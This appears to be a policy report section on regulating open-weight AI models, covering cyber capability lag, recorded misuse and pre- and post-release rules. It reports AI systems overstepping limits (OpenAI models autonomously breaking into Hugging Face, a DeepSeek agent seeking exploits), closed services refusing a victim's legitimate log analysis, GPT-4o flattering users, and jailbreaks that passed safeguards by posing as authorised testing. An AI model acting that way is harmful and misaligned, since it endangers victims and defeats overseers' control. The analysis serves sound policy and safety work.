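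K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models in the comparison ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so their scores measure what they can do rather than what a customer can get from them. The practical difference for an attacker choosing between K3 and a public version of a closed model is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

### Testing without the developer's permission

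Governments depend less on developers to test a model when its weights are open. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.AI could neither see the questions nor adjust the answers. With closed models, only the developer can supply a version without its outer safeguards. K3 was available only as a service when the two institutes tested it. They ran a limited selection of tests because of how it was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

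CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, so it could warn companies about the model but not influence the release.

Testers who run a model themselves also have to choose its settings, and those choices affect the score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI recommended. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.AI's published results to check that its setup worked. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

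CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, so CAISI calls them a lower bound. It did not test a version of the model with the refusals trained out. Anyone with the weights could run that stronger test, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS, and a government would not need the developer's permission.

### Tests since August 2026

Z.AI announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and considered it capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is less than half as many as GLM-5.2, so it needs less memory to run.

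Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier vary by source. In Z.AI's own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at building exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it to Mythos Preview, which was about five months older, because both could build complete exploits without human help. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many tests into one index for Epoch AI and put the model six to seven months behind. Counting back from August, that estimate places it at the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

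Barry's estimate is the best guide to general hacking ability, because Z.AI and Anthropic both have reasons to emphasise how capable GLM-5.3 is. Z.AI wants to sell a strong model, and Anthropic has argued for keeping such models closed. But the estimates also measure different things. A model can trail by half a year overall and by less in the skill its developer trained most, and that skill may be all an attacker needs for some attacks.

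Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, succeeding 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two weeks of preparation evidently did not make GLM-5.3's refusals strong, even against people who do not modify the weights.

The lag also varies with the ability tested and the method. Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability is shorter than Barry's figure for hacking. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind in general ability (six months) than in hacking (four months). A law that relied on the lag would have to specify which tests to use to measure it.

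Closed models have also improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder cyber range. It simulates a company with much stronger defences and has no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

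The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching it, and it lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI has not yet published results for an open-weight model on this range.

### Recorded misuse

A capability test shows what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether anyone has used it that way. Reports of real attacks are harder to interpret because they often leave out which model the attackers used or how they ran it.

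The most detailed account comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had connected DeepSeek to an open-source program that let the model run commands. In a session from May 2026, DeepSeek searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code and tried to use it. When its first approach failed, it looked for a more promising flaw without further instructions. None of these autonomous attempts succeeded. The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but by conventional, manual methods.

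DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this hacker used the company's own hosted service. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and blocked them, as OpenAI did when someone it believes was the same hacker tried its models. The case is evidence of weak safeguards on a hosted service, and the hacker could have done the same even if DeepSeek had never released any weights. But if DeepSeek had blocked the account, the hacker could have switched to a downloaded copy of the model.

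A more successful attack hit Taiwan's government in 2026. The Israeli company Dream says suspected Chinese hackers used open-source AI to steal more than 2,500 personnel records, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without blaming a particular state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The named components, Hermes and OpenClaw, are programs for running AI agents that work with many models, and CyberScoop does not name the models used. The attackers got past the safeguards by describing the work as an authorised security test, so they apparently hadn't modified the weights to remove refusals.

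Both attacks were discovered through files the attackers had left exposed. In the Zhuhai case, the AI agent itself had started a file server in the wrong folder. Developers of closed models can detect misuse more dependably because they can monitor how their models are used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic detected use of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Developers can't monitor private copies of open models this way, so the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how much misuse there is.

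### How Hugging Face used an open model in its defence

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network through a malicious dataset. It collected passwords and access keys and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. It first sent them to leading closed models through their developers' services. The services blocked the requests because logs full of attack commands look the same whether an attacker or a victim submits them.

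Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and prepare a model they can run themselves before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The models that carried out the intrusion were closed, so keeping their weights private had not kept them under control. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion as an incident during a model evaluation.

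Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this is overstated because criminals can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

Both have a point. The case shows the benefit to a company with expert staff and powerful computers, but few victims have either. Developers of closed models could provide part of this benefit by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A registered defender would avoid the refusals but would still have to send sensitive logs to another company during an attack.

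### What the lag means for a rule that covers only closed models

The White House's testing framework leaves out open-weight models, so a rule could plausibly restrict only closed ones. Such a rule might let a developer offer a closed model with a new hacking ability only to approved users and with strong safeguards. If a closed model gained this ability on 1 January and open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between May and August. Anyone who can run the weights would then have the ability without the restrictions.

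The rule would still give defenders time, which AISI argues is valuable because they can use the strongest closed models to prepare. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues say the partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and every affected organisation has to install it.

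A rule that also makes defenders wait uses up its own benefit. If L is the lag and d is the delay before defenders get the closed model, both in months, their head start H is:

H = L − d

If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a two-month review before a closed model's release leaves defenders a head start of two to five months. A seven-month review leaves them none, and the open model might then be the first version that most people can use. This calculation holds only if the review doesn't slow open developers. If they rely on training on the closed model's answers, the review would delay them too, and the head start would shrink by less.

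The rule would also change which models attackers choose. Unit 42 concluded that the hacker in Zhuhai chose the most permissive model available after finding Western services too restrictive. Stricter safeguards on closed models would push more attackers to do the same. They would be using models some months behind the frontier, which would be a real handicap against a well-defended company but would make little difference against one that hasn't installed last year's patches.

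The benefit shrinks as the lag gets shorter. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so a two-month review would have left defenders four to eight months. If the lag of four to seven months still holds, an open-weight model could match December's results on the Zero Energy network between April and July 2027, or earlier if the lag is counted from the release of the OpenAI models. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that those results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but advised British organisations to reassess their risks now.

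## Rules that apply before the weights are released

A rule that covers only closed models gives defenders a head start of a few months. To give them longer, a law would also have to cover open models and apply before developers publish the weights. In July 2026, American technology companies argued publicly over whether open models should face any such check before release.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

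On 24 July, eight days after Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Meta and 23 other companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed within days and Amazon soon after, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

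The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. Attackers can breach or misuse a closed model, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If most of the economy depends on a few closed models, a fault in one affects everyone who relies on it. Open models let many teams look for faults and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. Recent events supported this argument. OpenAI's closed models had just broken into Hugging Face, which then used an open model to analyse the attack.

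Their economic case is that companies and universities can build on open models without paying frontier prices or depending on a single supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models at home would give other countries the lead in them. It compares such rules to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese makers came to dominate markets elsewhere.

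Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said open models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily keep safeguards on them, monitor their use or withdraw them. He therefore wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

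Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He thinks people should test whether open models add risk rather than assume the answer.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he expects would not adopt the same limits. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics also suspect regulatory capture, because stricter scrutiny of open models would benefit closed developers. The signatories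 have commercial interests too. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that Nvidia sells the hardware that runs downloaded models.

Both sides oppose a general ban, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. A closed developer could add filters or restrict its customers. An open developer can't rely on either, and attackers can train away its model's refusals, so it would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Masnick (2026) complains in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes these models good. That overstates the effect on most of today's models, but it could become more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

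The letter's signatories welcome evaluation and attacks by friendly testers, but they don't say whether the law should require these before release or what should follow a bad result. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi argues that no law can both let everyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. This seems right for any model whose dangerous abilities survive its safeguards, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a model must be before the law stops its release.

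### Marginal risk as a test for release

One answer is to judge a release by its marginal risk, a measure that OpenAI used for GPT-OSS:

M = R₁ − R₀

R₁ is the risk of misuse if the developer publishes the weights, and R₀ is the risk if it does not. If a model's instructions for growing a common bacterium are no better than those already in a textbook, M is close to zero, even though someone could misuse the instructions.

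Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues brought this idea into AI policy in work published between late 2023 and 2024. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, they argued that policymakers should compare an open model with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They found little evidence of added danger at the time and advised against blanket restrictions.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring those models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA advised the government to leave weights unrestricted while collecting evidence, and to keep restrictions available for later. It admitted that measuring marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult",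 according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also wanted the government to track how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones, according to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Britain's AI Security Institute has since measured this lag for hacking, so the government now has some of the evidence that NTIA lacked.

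The result of a marginal-risk test depends on what counts as already available. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could build complete exploits in April 2026, but only selected partners could use it. An open model with the same ability would have greatly expanded what criminals could do, even though the ability already existed. The baseline should therefore be what an attacker can already get, which excludes closed models restricted to approved users.

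Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company applied the test to its Inkling models in 2026. Its staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, and four outside organisations ran their own tests. The company then used fine-tuning to produce versions that complied with harmful requests. Even these gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models, so the company published the weights. It calls such a finding important but "not sufficient", because a model that is no more capable than others may still be easier to misuse.

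The small increases that Wallace and colleagues warned about can add up quickly. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 10% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution modest, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Comparing each new model with those already released also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone.

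Regulators could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a particular date. This would show how much risk has increased since then, but blocking a new release would not undo the earlier ones. Regulators need to know the marginal risk to judge whether blocking a release would help, and the total risk to judge how much society needs to spend on other defences. A law therefore needs both measures, along with an absolute limit for abilities that no open model yet has.

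### Disclosure without a limit on release

The table compares the main designs for acting before release.

| Design | What the public learns | What it restricts | Who decides on release | If a foreign developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal disclosure duties | Risk plans and summaries of tests | Nothing | The developer | The public loses the documents but can test the weights |
| Mandatory assessment | Test results, if the law requires publication | Models above a danger threshold | A government agency, advised by testers | Attackers use the foreign model |
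| Voluntary risk framework | Model cards, evaluation data and reports | Models the developer judges too risky | The developer | Nothing compels it to comply |
| Delayed release | The model's behaviour at first, the weights later | The date of release | The developer, or a regulator that sets the delay | The benefit of the delay ends when a rival publishes |
| Scheduled release for a legal benefit | The weights of models that might otherwise stay closed | Participants' models that fail an evaluation | Developers choose to join; evaluators clear each model | Users gain a domestic alternative, but the foreign model remains available |

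California's SB 53 imposes equal disclosure duties. These put some pressure on a developer whose own results look alarming, but they don't stop the release.

SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the weights. Requiring the report a month earlier would make it more useful, because outsiders could challenge the tests while the developer could still change its mind about the release. The developer would keep the final decision, so the requirement wouldn't amount to a licensing system.

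Disclosure also loses the least when a foreign developer refuses to take part, because outsiders can run many of the missing tests themselves.

### Mandatory assessment

Amodei had outlined a stricter system in a June essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or later withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei's precedent is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve aircraft before they carry passengers.

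The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after release. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If the weights had been public, people could have kept using their copies. With an open model, the agency can decide only once, before release, so it should base that decision on a version that testers have fine-tuned to remove refusals and strengthen dangerous skills.

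The law also has to identify which models need the assessment. A compute threshold would miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a cheap capability test could find them. Ten attempts by GLM-5.2 at AISI's simulated company network would cost about 460 dollars at list price, not counting staff time. Developers could run a few such tests on every new model, and only models with high scores would need a full assessment. A regulator would have to check some results itself, because a developer could avoid the assessment by testing carelessly.

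Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable, but the delay need not be long. The American and British institutes published their first results on K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot opened its service, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days. Testing whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work would probably take longer. Holding back a closed model delays defenders who want to use it, but delaying an open one gives them more time to prepare with the closed models they already have.

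The worry about China is harder to answer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. If the United States tested only American models, attackers could use an untested Chinese one, and he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop them. A national test helps most when a domestic developer is about to publish the first open model with some dangerous ability. That would seldom happen in the United States today, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

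Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks, because such attacks threaten China too. He also wants to limit exports of advanced chips, which would make it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. Chip controls could slow the development of such models, but they can't force developers to test them. Moonshot has already responded to scarce compute by training more efficiently.

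Tiers would be less rigid than a single pass mark. Özcan and colleagues propose matching the degree of openness to the safety a developer can demonstrate. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that the most advanced weights might eventually go only to verified users. Such access could preserve independent research on models that fail the test for full release. But the licence would have to forbid verified users from passing the weights on, so the model would lose the EU's open-source exemption. A single leak would also end control over who has the weights.

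### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The most detailed scheme for setting a stricter limit on open models comes from China. In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, ask developers to judge a planned release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people run the model and who supervises it | Anyone can run it in any setting, without central monitoring |
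| Threat source (T) | Who or what could cause harm | Attackers at every level of skill get it at once |
| Enabling capability (C) | What the model can do without extra safeguards | Testers must measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well society can withstand the harm | Defenders can adapt the model too, if they act quickly enough |

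A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The comparison is a matter of judgement, and Tse and colleagues set no numbers for it. The main consequence of this rule is that an open model reaches the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For example, a regulator might allow a closed model to score up to 60 on an imaginary scale of hacking ability, because its developer can block accounts and filter requests. If fine-tuning could add eight points and the test could be wrong by five, the limit for an open model would be 47, before any further reduction for the lack of monitoring.

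For the threat dimension, a developer has to set the limit with the most capable team that might retrain the model in mind, not just unskilled users. Most people lack the skill or equipment to retrain a frontier model, but one professional team can remove its safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have uncensored or fine-tuned for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access, for example by offering the model as a service or admitting only vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. The requirement for the green zone is stricter than anything in SB 53, because a developer can't meet it by showing that the unmodified model refuses dangerous requests.

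The resilience dimension is harder to apply to open weights. Under the framework, the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a vulnerable one, but published weights reach every country at once. A developer that relies on American hospitals to install patches quickly would also expose hospitals elsewhere that can't. To be safe, it would have to judge the risk by the resilience of the least prepared places its model could affect.

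Another weakness of the framework is that it bases scrutiny on a model's distance from the frontier instead of its danger. An open model would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit if it exceeds the best closed models, standard tests if it matches them, and simplified tests if it is well below them. This limits the burden on small developers, but open models usually trail by some months, so few would face the top level of scrutiny. A model seven months behind GPT-6.2 Astra might still be able to break into a well-defended network. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether accumulated gains have changed the threshold, but an absolute capability limit would be a stronger safeguard.

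Under the framework, developers should also publish model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, and say whether their safety monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answers. They should repeat the affected tests after any major change, including a move from a hosted service to published weights.

All of this is voluntary, and developers decide which zone their own models belong in. Still, the document weakens Sacks's claim that China will not accept similar constraints, because Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, helped write a standard for open models that is stricter than American law. It is less clear how strictly Z.AI will apply it. The framework cites GLM-5.3's release as a good example of staged access, but Anthropic's researchers got past that model's safeguards in most of their attempts without modifying the weights.

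### Delaying release while defenders prepare

A delay can reduce the harm from a release without preventing it. Software companies already use this approach for security flaws, when a researcher tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before publishing. Thinking Machines proposes several stages for models:

- Trusted defenders get early access through the developer's service, so that they can find flaws and repair them.
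- Some defenders can also fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals under controlled conditions.
- The public uses a monitored service, which lets the developer see what people try to do with it.
- The developer publishes the weights if the evidence from the other stages supports it.

Fine-tuning on the developer's servers provides many of the benefits of open weights. Users can adapt the model with their own data, while the developer can still monitor them and cut off their access. But users can't work offline, and they depend on the developer to keep the service running.

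A delay also lets outsiders study a model while the developer can still change its decision to release the weights. K3 was available only as a service for eleven days, and testers had time for only a few hacking tests. With a longer wait and access to the model, researchers could fine-tune it and examine its internals before the release. If the developer also had to publish its risk report at the start of the wait, the public could compare the report's claims with the testers' findings.

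How long developers should wait before releasing weights depends on the threat. Software companies can repair many flaws within weeks, although their customers may take months to install the repairs. Defenders already had a head start of four to seven months from closed models, and Z.AI's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 added only about a tenth to it. Against a pandemic virus, even a year might be too short, for the reasons Amodei gives. A delay therefore works much better against hacking than against biological threats, where a dangerous model would have to stay closed until society had much stronger defences.

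Someone also has to decide when the wait ends. Thinking Machines doesn't want the stages to lead automatically to publication, but it admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether defenders are ready. A legislator could avoid these questions by fixing a waiting period, such as 90 days. Developers could plan for it and a regulator could easily enforce it, but it would be too long for a harmless model and too short for a very dangerous one. The law could instead set a minimum period and let a regulator extend it based on evidence from the tests.

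A delay before release does little good unless competitors also wait. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same month and only one waits, defenders have only until the other releases its weights to prepare. The company that waited also loses customers. Developers in several countries could agree on a common minimum delay, and a short one would be easier for them to accept than a system that let a foreign government veto their releases.

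### Scheduled releases in return for a legal benefit

Governments can also offer developers incentives to release models safely. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against the theft and copying of their models. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill intended to stop that law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that laboratories claiming antitrust protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

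Gupta and colleagues want to give users an alternative to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. They cite a 2025 test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. In the same study, OpenAI's open-weight model resisted outsiders' attempts to control it through hidden instructions at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Open models can therefore differ greatly in how safe they are for ordinary businesses, but the difference matters much less to attackers, who can retrain either model or choose the weaker one.

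This is the only design in the table that would increase transparency by opening models that might otherwise stay closed. Researchers could examine models from laboratories that now give them little more than a chat interface. The public would still need the evaluators' reports to learn how those laboratories manage risk.

The trade depends on finding models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish. Gupta and colleagues think such models exist, but only within a narrow range of capability. At present, a laboratory could probably meet both conditions by publishing a model that roughly matches the best Chinese one, because the marginal risk would be small. If Chinese developers publish more dangerous models, however, an American model will have to be more capable to compete, and it may then fail an absolute test of danger. The schedule would also put evaluators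 under pressure to approve a model before a fixed date. The law could reduce that pressure by letting a laboratory substitute an older or smaller model without losing its antitrust protection.

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, proposes requiring large laboratories to publish scaled-down versions of their biggest closed models, trained in a similar way and partly on the larger models' outputs. Outsiders could study the small models for faults that the originals might share. Releasing them would be less risky than releasing the full models, but the evidence would also be less valuable, since a small model may lack the abilities that worry legislators most.

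The government could offer developers money instead of the antitrust benefit. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to domestic developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so it could require evidence that a model remained acceptably safe after fine-tuning. A developer that disliked the terms could decline the money.

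Neither kind of incentive applies to Moonshot or Z.AI. Hedlin expects an indirect effect, because as long as the United States has few open models of its own, an American proposal for joint limits on them looks like an attempt to hold China back. If both countries published frontier models, the limits would restrict developers in both, and the two governments might agree more easily on the global tests that Amodei wants.

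## Rules that apply after the weights are released

No country can make every foreign developer submit its models for testing, and testers will sometimes clear a model that turns out to be dangerous. Legislators therefore also need rules for weights that are already public. Most of their usual tools depend on the developer still controlling the model. After release, legislators have to rely on whoever distributes the weights, runs them for customers or publishes modified versions.

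### What a recall can still stop

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not do the same for the larger GPT-OSS model, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

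Governments also cannot cut off access to a model once its weights are public. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and Fable 5 stayed off for nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order. Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place".

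A recall or emergency order for an open-weight model could make the developer close its own service, delete the official download page and stop developing the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can still find a copy. Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run on their own machines, so removing it from every hosted service would cut off most of its users for now. Removing a model that fits on one workstation would achieve much less.

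### Why developers have little to report

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer can't monitor downloaded copies of its model or investigate their misuse. The developer therefore lacks most of the information that an incident report would contain.

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, according to Rep. Trahan's office, developers would have to report four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Unauthorised access can't occur once anyone may download the weights. Harm and loss of control may occur on machines the developer never sees, and a deceptive copy would be deceiving whoever runs it, not the developer. An open-weight developer could therefore comply fully and report nothing for years, and a regulator who judged safety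 by the number of reports would conclude that open models were the safest.

Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals instead. Developers can study abuse of similar closed services, watch the modified versions that people publish, and share warnings with other companies. If criminals are using a closed model to write convincing phishing emails, others are probably using open models for the same purpose. These signals can show which kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is.

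### Duties on hosts and repositories

*Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, explains that open weights divide control among several parties. One organisation trains the model, a repository distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a company builds it into a product. Each party can see and do different things, so the law should place different obligations on each.

| Who | What they can see | What a law could require | What it would miss |
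|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Uploads, downloads and documentation | Records of ancestry, a reporting channel, removal of versions made for serious harm | Copies passed on elsewhere |
| Host that runs the model for customers | Requests and accounts | Identity checks, monitoring, incident reports | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Publisher of a modified version | The change and its effects | Disclosure and new safety tests | Versions nobody publishes |

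A company that hosts an open-weight model has almost as much control over its customers' use as the developer of a closed model. For models above a danger threshold, a law could require hosts to identify customers, look for patterns of abuse and report serious incidents. These duties would cover a lot of use. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Attackers use hosted services too. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service even though the weights were free to download. Stricter hosts would push some attackers towards running private copies, which takes hardware and skill.

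Repositories cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it, but they can act on the files they host. Tech Policy Press argues that a government ban on a dangerous model could reach both repositories and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its comparison with copyright law is fair, but it also suggests that a ban would have limits, since pirated films remain easy to find. A ban would still make a dangerous model harder to get and less attractive to legitimate businesses.

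Repositories would struggle to find dangerous files on their own. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms already have trouble identifying models that break their rules. Fine-tuning every upload to see what it could do would cost far too much. It is more realistic to require repositories to investigate credible reports than to search everything they host.

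Powers to remove models can also be abused. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited a licence to justify this. A law that orders removals should require published reasons and a quick appeal. In the United States, courts may strike down a law that lacks either. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are legally speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

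Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to unmonitored use. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already make it easy to run smaller models privately. Gomes would rather build controls into chips to verify what they are running. These controls might eventually cover private copies, but they would not affect processors people already own, and they raise serious civil liberties concerns. The objection is a good reason to let hosts keep serving a risky model under supervision where possible, rather than ordering them all to drop it.

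### Duties on people who modify a model

The EU makes a modifier responsible for a new version mainly when the change uses a large share of the original training compute. Gomes calls this a blind spot because the most dangerous changes are among the cheapest. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers undermined the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service with ten training examples and less than 20 cents. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

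A better rule would depend on what the modification does and whether the modifier publishes the result. The law could require anyone who publishes a modified version to name the original model, describe the change and say whether they retested the safeguards. For models with dangerous abilities, it could also forbid publishing versions with the refusals removed. Regulators could rarely detect private modifications, but they can see published ones. Publication also lets one skilled team supply thousands of people who couldn't do the work themselves.

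Many people who modify a model weaken its safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals. A hospital that teaches a model its own vocabulary may not notice this, so it would benefit from running the same refusal test before and after, which takes little effort compared with the duties of a full provider. Gomes expects companies that sell products containing a modified model to be liable for defects under the EU's revised product liability rules, which would also give them a financial reason to test the model.

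Model versions that refuse fewer requests also have legitimate uses, as Hugging Face found when closed models would not analyse its attack logs. For models without dangerous abilities, a clear label is enough.

### Channels for reporting flaws and incidents

Hosts, modifiers and victims have evidence that the developer lacks, so a reporting system has to accept reports from all of them. California already lets the public report incidents, but its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to read the reports. Reports would be more useful if someone checked each one and passed it to the developer, the main hosts and the publishers of modified versions. A flaw in a base model can persist in every product built on it, and nobody can push a correction to all of those products.

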